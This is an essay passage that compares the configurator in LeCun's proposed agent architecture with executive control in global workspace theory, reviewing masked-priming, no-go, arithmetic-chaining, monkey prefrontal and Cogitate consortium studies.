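| Updates at each subgoal, using summaries such as the cost | Responds to progress but not to what the agent has found | No objection to it |
| Updates within a subgoal, using contents | Could supply the loop | Useful but optional |

If the theory requires top-down attention, the word "preconfigures" matters a great deal. LeCun's agent would need either the configurator in the last row or modules that respond to one another's contents, as AFGW's modules do. Either way, it would also need a workspace, and his text does not clearly give it one.

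If global workspace theory requires only competition and broadcast, an agent can meet its requirements even if the configurator acts only once per task. But the case for equating the configurator with the theory's attention is then weaker, because the configurator adapts the agent to a task, while a workspace in this version of the theory could select its contents without reference to a task. An engineer could then remove the configurator without removing anything the theory requires.

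## Experiments on whether executive control and conscious access come apart

Experiments on people can test how much executive control depends on a workspace. If a stimulus that people never consciously see can change which task they prepare for, then information can direct executive control without entering the workspace. In that case, finding a configurator in a machine would be little evidence that the machine had a workspace. If some kinds of control work only with consciously seen information, executive control and the workspace are more closely connected.

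Most of these experiments use masking. A shape or letter, called the prime, appears very briefly, and another pattern shown shortly afterwards prevents people from seeing it. The experimenters then measure whether the prime affected what people did next.

### Unseen cues for a task

Lau and Passingham (2007), in *Unconscious activation of the cognitive control system in the human prefrontal cortex*, asked people to judge either whether a word had two syllables or whether it named a concrete object. A diamond or square shown before each word indicated which judgment to make. A smaller diamond or square, the prime, appeared before this instruction and sometimes indicated the other task. When it did, people performed worse, even though they could identify the primes only at chance level. Activity fell in the brain areas that serve the instructed task and rose in those that serve the other one,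 which suggests that people had begun to prepare the wrong task. The priming effect was also associated with activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in executive control.

The evidence from the scans is fairly thin. The study scanned 12 people, according to Leonard and Chiu in *What You Set Is Not What You See*. In the figures that Bownds (2007) reproduces from the study, the p value was 0.019 for the fall in activity and 0.045 for the rise, the latter just under the conventional limit of 0.05. Leonard and Chiu also point out that the experiment had no neutral prime, meaning a prime that stood for neither task. Without that comparison, the prefrontal activity could reflect either preparation for two tasks or the detection of a conflict between them.

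The main objection is that people may have seen some of the primes. Lau and Passingham tried to rule this out by varying the delay between prime and instruction. The instruction hid the prime well at a delay of 83 milliseconds and less well at 16 milliseconds. Only the well-hidden primes affected performance, the opposite of what we would expect if the effect came from seeing them.

Weibel, Giersch and colleagues (2013), in *Unconscious Task Set Priming With Phonological and Semantic Tasks*, found weaknesses in this argument. Sensitivity to the primes (d′, which is zero at chance) was 0.05 in the hidden condition and 0.26 in the visible one. For an unbiased person choosing between two shapes, those values correspond to about 51 and 55 per cent correct, so even the "visible" primes were barely visible. The visible primes also appeared much closer to the instruction, which may have left too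 little time for them to have an effect. Mixing the two kinds of trial could also have made the hidden primes easier to see, an effect Lin (2014) found in a separate study of visual awareness.

Weibel, Dehaene and colleagues therefore ran a stricter version in two experiments, which differed in the delay between prime and instruction. They showed a letter as the prime for 12 milliseconds, masked it 24 milliseconds later, and never showed anyone a visible prime. Nobody reported seeing a letter, and when asked to guess which one had appeared, people were right 49.7 per cent of the time in one experiment and 49.8 per cent in the other. To check whether the prime merely helped people recognise the instruction, the researchers also had them identify the instruction letter without judging a word.

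| Delay from prime to instruction | People analysed | Time saved in identifying the letter | Time saved in judging the word, when the task stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 ms | 17 | 40.6 ms | −8 ms |
| 84 ms | 15 | 21.7 ms | 24 ms |

With the longer delay, the prime helped less with recognising the letter but more with the task, so faster recognition is unlikely to explain the whole effect. In earlier work by Mattler, people judged either the pitch or the timbre of a sound. Priming was absent at delays of 34 and 51 milliseconds and grew between 68 and 119 milliseconds. Both sets of results suggest that an unseen cue needs time to prepare people for a task.

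Reuss and colleagues removed the visible instruction on some trials and let people choose between two tasks. Manly, Fish and colleagues (2014) report in *Unconscious Priming of Task-Switching Generalizes to an Untrained Task* that people chose the task indicated by the hidden cue 53.9 per cent of the time. But when asked to identify the cue, they were also right 53.3 per cent of the time. Someone who saw the cue clearly on one trial in fifteen and guessed on the rest would get that score, and following the cue on those few trials would account for most of the bias in their choices. However, people who were better at identifying the cue did not show more priming, which is evidence against this explanation.

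In all these studies, people had consciously learned which shape or letter stood for which task. *Momentary Conscious Pairing Eliminates Unconscious-Stimulus Influences on Task Selection* argues that an unseen prime might then only trigger a response the person had deliberately set up. Manly and colleagues avoided this by training people with an unseen square that always came before a visible triangle, which stood for one task, and an unseen diamond that always came before a visible hexagon, which stood for the other. They then replaced the visible shapes with tones and paired the primes with the tasks at random. On trials where the task changed, the 33 participants took 2,834 milliseconds after a prime that matched the task and 3,062 after one that did not.

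However, primes had no effect overall, because people tended to be slower after a matching prime on trials where the task stayed the same. Weibel and colleagues had instead found more priming when the task stayed the same. Together, the studies are reasonable evidence that unseen cues can influence task preparation, but the effects are small and their pattern differs between studies.

In a review of masked priming, Ansorge, Kunde and Kiefer (2014) conclude that people can use unseen stimuli in a task they have already set up, but that setting up a new task depends on conscious vision. Lau and Passingham's volunteers knew both tasks before the first prime appeared. An unseen diamond could influence which of two existing sets of settings they used, much as a low battery might make a robot recharge instead of fetching a screw. No experiment of this kind shows an unseen cue producing a new set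 of settings, and a configurator would have to produce one to handle a task for the first time.

### Unseen signals to stop

Stopping an action is another function of executive control. Van Gaal and colleagues (2010), in *Unconscious activation of the prefrontal no-go network*, asked people to respond quickly unless a "no-go" signal appeared, and on some trials masked the signal so strongly that people did not see it. The unseen signals could still activate prefrontal areas involved in inhibition, especially the inferior frontal cortex and the pre-supplementary motor area. When they did, people responded substantially more slowly, as if they had tried to stop and failed, and stronger activation was associated with greater slowing.

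The correlation is useful evidence because it connects the prefrontal activity to behaviour. Activity alone could be a by-product of the signal passing through the brain. Still, an unseen signal mostly delayed the response, while a seen one could prevent it.

*Dissociable brain mechanisms underlying the conscious and unconscious control of behavior* measured two electrical brain responses to seen and unseen stop signals in a similar task. The results suggest where the difference arises. The earlier response, the N2, varied with how well people stopped after a seen signal and with how much they slowed after an unseen one, so it probably reflects the start of inhibition in both cases. The later response, the P3, was much weaker and shorter after unseen signals. Workspace theorists have often treated a late response like this as a sign that information has entered the workspace. If they are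 right, control can begin before information enters the workspace, although it may need the workspace to be fully effective.

*The Flexible Nature of Unconscious Cognition* reports that unseen no-go signals still affected frontal activity when their meaning changed from trial to trial. This makes habit a less likely explanation than it is in the usual design, where a signal keeps the same meaning for hundreds of trials. However, people learned the current meaning from a visible cue, so they set the rule consciously before the unseen stimulus triggered it.

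### Passing a result from one operation to the next

The best-known evidence that some executive control needs conscious access comes from a 2009 study in which Jérôme Sackur and Dehaene tested whether people could do arithmetic on digits they had not consciously seen. *How Awareness Changes the Relative Weights of Evidence During Human Decision-Making* recounts that people did better than chance at addition alone and at comparison alone, but could add and then compare the result only when they had consciously seen the digit.

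Suppose the task is to add 2 to a digit and say whether the result is more than 5. If the digit is 4, the right answer is yes, but someone who skips the addition and compares 4 with 5 will answer no. To answer correctly, the comparison process has to receive the sum from the addition process. According to global workspace theory, this should be difficult without consciousness, because the sum may never reach the comparison process unless it is broadcast.

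Butlin and colleagues describe this ability in their fourth condition as querying modules in succession. If people can pass results along in this way only through the workspace, then whatever orders the steps of a complex task in the human brain depends on the workspace. A configurator that guided an agent from one operation to the next would then be doing something that requires conscious access in people.

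But the result has another explanation. *How Awareness Changes the Relative Weights of Evidence* suggests that the same chain of processing may exist for seen and unseen digits, and that an unseen digit simply provides too little evidence to get past the first step. Simple arithmetic shows how serious this problem could be. Suppose that each step is a choice between two options, that each goes right 55 per cent of the time, and that two errors cancel out. The final answer is then right with probability

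0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505.

If each step is right 55 per cent of the time, the final answer will be right 50.5 per cent of the time, and an experimenter would need about 40,000 trials to distinguish that from chance with reasonable confidence. If each step is right 95 per cent of the time, the final answer will be right 90.5 per cent of the time. A chain that worked in the same way for seen and unseen digits could therefore appear to work only for seen ones. The calculation assumes that the second step is as unreliable as the first. If the second step were perfect, the final answer for unseen digits would be right 55 per cent of the time, and the chain would be much easier to detect.

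Some researchers also report that people can combine two numbers they don't consciously see. *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* describes such findings, including ones on arithmetic, as evidence that the brain can form a new representation from several unconscious ones. These findings challenge a strict division between simple unconscious processing and complex conscious processing. They don't directly contradict Sackur and Dehaene, since a single operation can combine two numbers without passing a result to another operation.

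Dehaene's account of number priming also allows for some unconscious sequences. People decide faster whether a number is above or below 5 when it follows an unseen number on the same side of 5. According to *The Flexibility of Nonconsciously Deployed Cognitive Processes*, Dehaene and colleagues think that people consciously prepare a "chain of processes" from the instructions and then apply it unconsciously to the unseen number. People would need the workspace to put together a new chain, or to send a result somewhere the existing chain does not lead.

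### Redirecting attention

In *No Selective Attentional Shift despite Prefrontal Activation during a Working-Memory Task*, Pedale, Karampela and Eriksson (2025) tested whether an unseen object can make people redirect their attention. A visible cue told 27 people which of two shapes to remember and on which side of the screen it would probably appear. On some trials, the target shape appeared on the other side. The researchers hid the shapes by showing them faintly to one eye while bright patterns flashed in the other. A few seconds later, people said whether a marker was at the same height as the target shape had been.

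| | Sensitivity (d′) when the cue gave the right side | Sensitivity (d′) when it gave the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| Seen shapes | 3.19 | 2.32 |
| Unseen shapes | 0.15 | −0.07 |

People could remember something about an unseen shape when it appeared on the side where they expected it, but performed at chance when it appeared on the other side. Lateral prefrontal cortex was more active after unseen shapes than on trials with no shape, whichever side the shape was on. The researchers also examined a parietal region that helps to redirect attention, but it showed no such response. Pedale and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal activity was an attempt at control that was too weak to move attention.

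In this experiment, shapes could redirect attention only if they were consciously seen. A robot whose perception is set to detect screws would similarly need to redirect its attention when a fire starts.

This experiment has the same weakness as the arithmetic experiment, because the unseen shapes had little effect to begin with. Even with seen shapes, a wrong cue reduced sensitivity by 27 per cent. The same percentage reduction for unseen shapes would have left a d′ of 0.11, difficult to tell from zero with 27 people. Pedale and colleagues also acknowledge that the brain results would not remain statistically significant after correction for the number of regions they tested.

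Horga and Maia (2012), in *Conscious and unconscious processes in cognitive control*, suggest that conscious and unconscious control may use largely the same circuits and computations, and differ mostly in the quality of the representations involved. This would explain both the successes and the failures of unconscious control. A weak representation of a diamond could be enough to favour one prepared task but not to survive two operations or pull attention across a screen. If they are right, these experiments may tell us more about which tasks need a strong signal than about which need a workspace. Supporters of workspace theory can reply that a strong signal and access to the workspace are hard to separate in a brain, because entering the workspace is what amplifies and sustains a signal.

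### Control signals and contents in the same cortex

The experiments with unseen cues concern control over tasks and responses, while work on monkeys has looked at control over particular contents. In *Representation of Attended Versus Remembered Locations in Prefrontal Cortex* (2004), Lebedev, Messinger and colleagues recorded from single neurons while monkeys attended to a stimulus at one location and remembered another, unmarked location. More neurons represented the attended location than the remembered one, so much of the activity that researchers had interpreted as short-term memory may reflect attention.

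In *Shared mechanisms underlie the control of working memory and attention* (2021), Matthew Panichello and Timothy Buschman trained monkeys on two tasks. In one, the monkey saw several items, held them in memory, and then learned which one it would need. In the other, it learned in advance which item to attend to. Similar patterns of prefrontal activity represented the choice in both tasks, whereas parietal and visual areas represented the two kinds of choice independently. The results suggest that prefrontal cortex has a general way of selecting items, whether they come from the senses or from memory.

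They also found that selection changed how prefrontal cortex represented the chosen item. Before selection, each remembered item had its own separate pattern of activity. Afterwards, prefrontal cortex represented the chosen item in a common format that guided the monkey's response, so a later process could read it in the same way whichever item it was.

This is much closer to picking an item than anything LeCun describes the configurator doing. If his agent remembered a screw and a pen, a comparable controller could choose the screw and put it into a form the planner could use. The signal that makes this choice could still be a setting, because an instruction such as "use the upper item" doesn't have to specify what the item is. But prefrontal cortex contained both the signal and the item it acted on.

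The study provides evidence for a shared mechanism for selecting contents, which a workspace could use. It doesn't show that selection requires consciousness, because it didn't compare choices the monkeys were aware of with choices they were unaware of.

### Reading perception from prefrontal cortex

Global workspace theory predicts that prefrontal cortex helps represent what a person consciously sees. Its main rival in the largest test so far was integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal structure and places it mostly towards the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories and researchers who favoured neither agreed on predictions in advance. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan, and Dehaene is a co-author.

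The group, known as the Cogitate Consortium, published its results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). The consortium studied 256 people using functional MRI, magnetic recordings from outside the head and electrodes inside it. The participants looked at clearly visible images, such as faces and objects, that stayed on the screen for different lengths of time.

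The researchers could use prefrontal activity to decode some of what people saw, including whether an image showed a face or an object, which agrees with workspace theory. But prefrontal cortex carried only limited information about certain other features of the images. If the workspace makes all the content of a conscious experience available, and prefrontal cortex is a central part of that workspace, we would expect to find more of the content there.

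The timing was a larger problem for the theory. Workspace theorists had predicted that prefrontal cortex would ignite when an image appeared and again when it vanished, because what the person was conscious of changed at both moments. It responded strongly when the image appeared, but the researchers generally found no ignition when the image vanished. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that insensitive measurements can't explain this, because other areas responded when the image vanished and the same prefrontal sites had responded when it appeared. The results also didn't support integrated information theory's central prediction of sustained synchrony among areas at the back of the cortex.

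Workspace theorists have argued in print that how long an image lasted was irrelevant to the task, so people may not have paid attention to its disappearance and the change may never have entered the workspace. However, the theory's supporters already knew the task when they agreed to the prediction. The missing features may be encoded in prefrontal cortex in a signal too fine-grained for these methods to detect, or other parts of the workspace network may carry them. Further tests are under way in animals, where researchers can record from many more neurons. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in monkeys and mice.

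### From prefrontal cortex to an unbuilt module

LeCun likens the configurator to prefrontal cortex. Evidence that unseen cues and stop signals engage this region fits a configurator that works outside the workspace, as Baars's unconscious contexts do. The monkey recordings and the Cogitate results fit less well, because they show that the same region also represents contents. "Prefrontal" is too broad a label to show whether the configurator issues only settings.

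LeCun compares the configurator to human executive control. A configurator that did everything executive control does in people would sometimes have to pass the result of one operation to another that was not already connected to it. If Sackur and Dehaene's explanation of their result is right, people need a workspace to do this. The experiments don't imply that a machine would need one too. An engineer can connect an adding module directly to a comparing module, or store the result where both can read it. The signal for the digit would also be as strong after the first operation as before it, unlike the signal for a masked digit in a human brain.

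Experiments on prefrontal cortex can show which jobs one brain region combines and which of those jobs people can do without awareness, but they can't determine the details of the configurator that LeCun left unspecified. Its builders would have to decide whether it reads a full description of the screw or only a number from the cost module, and either design would fit his comparison to prefrontal cortex.
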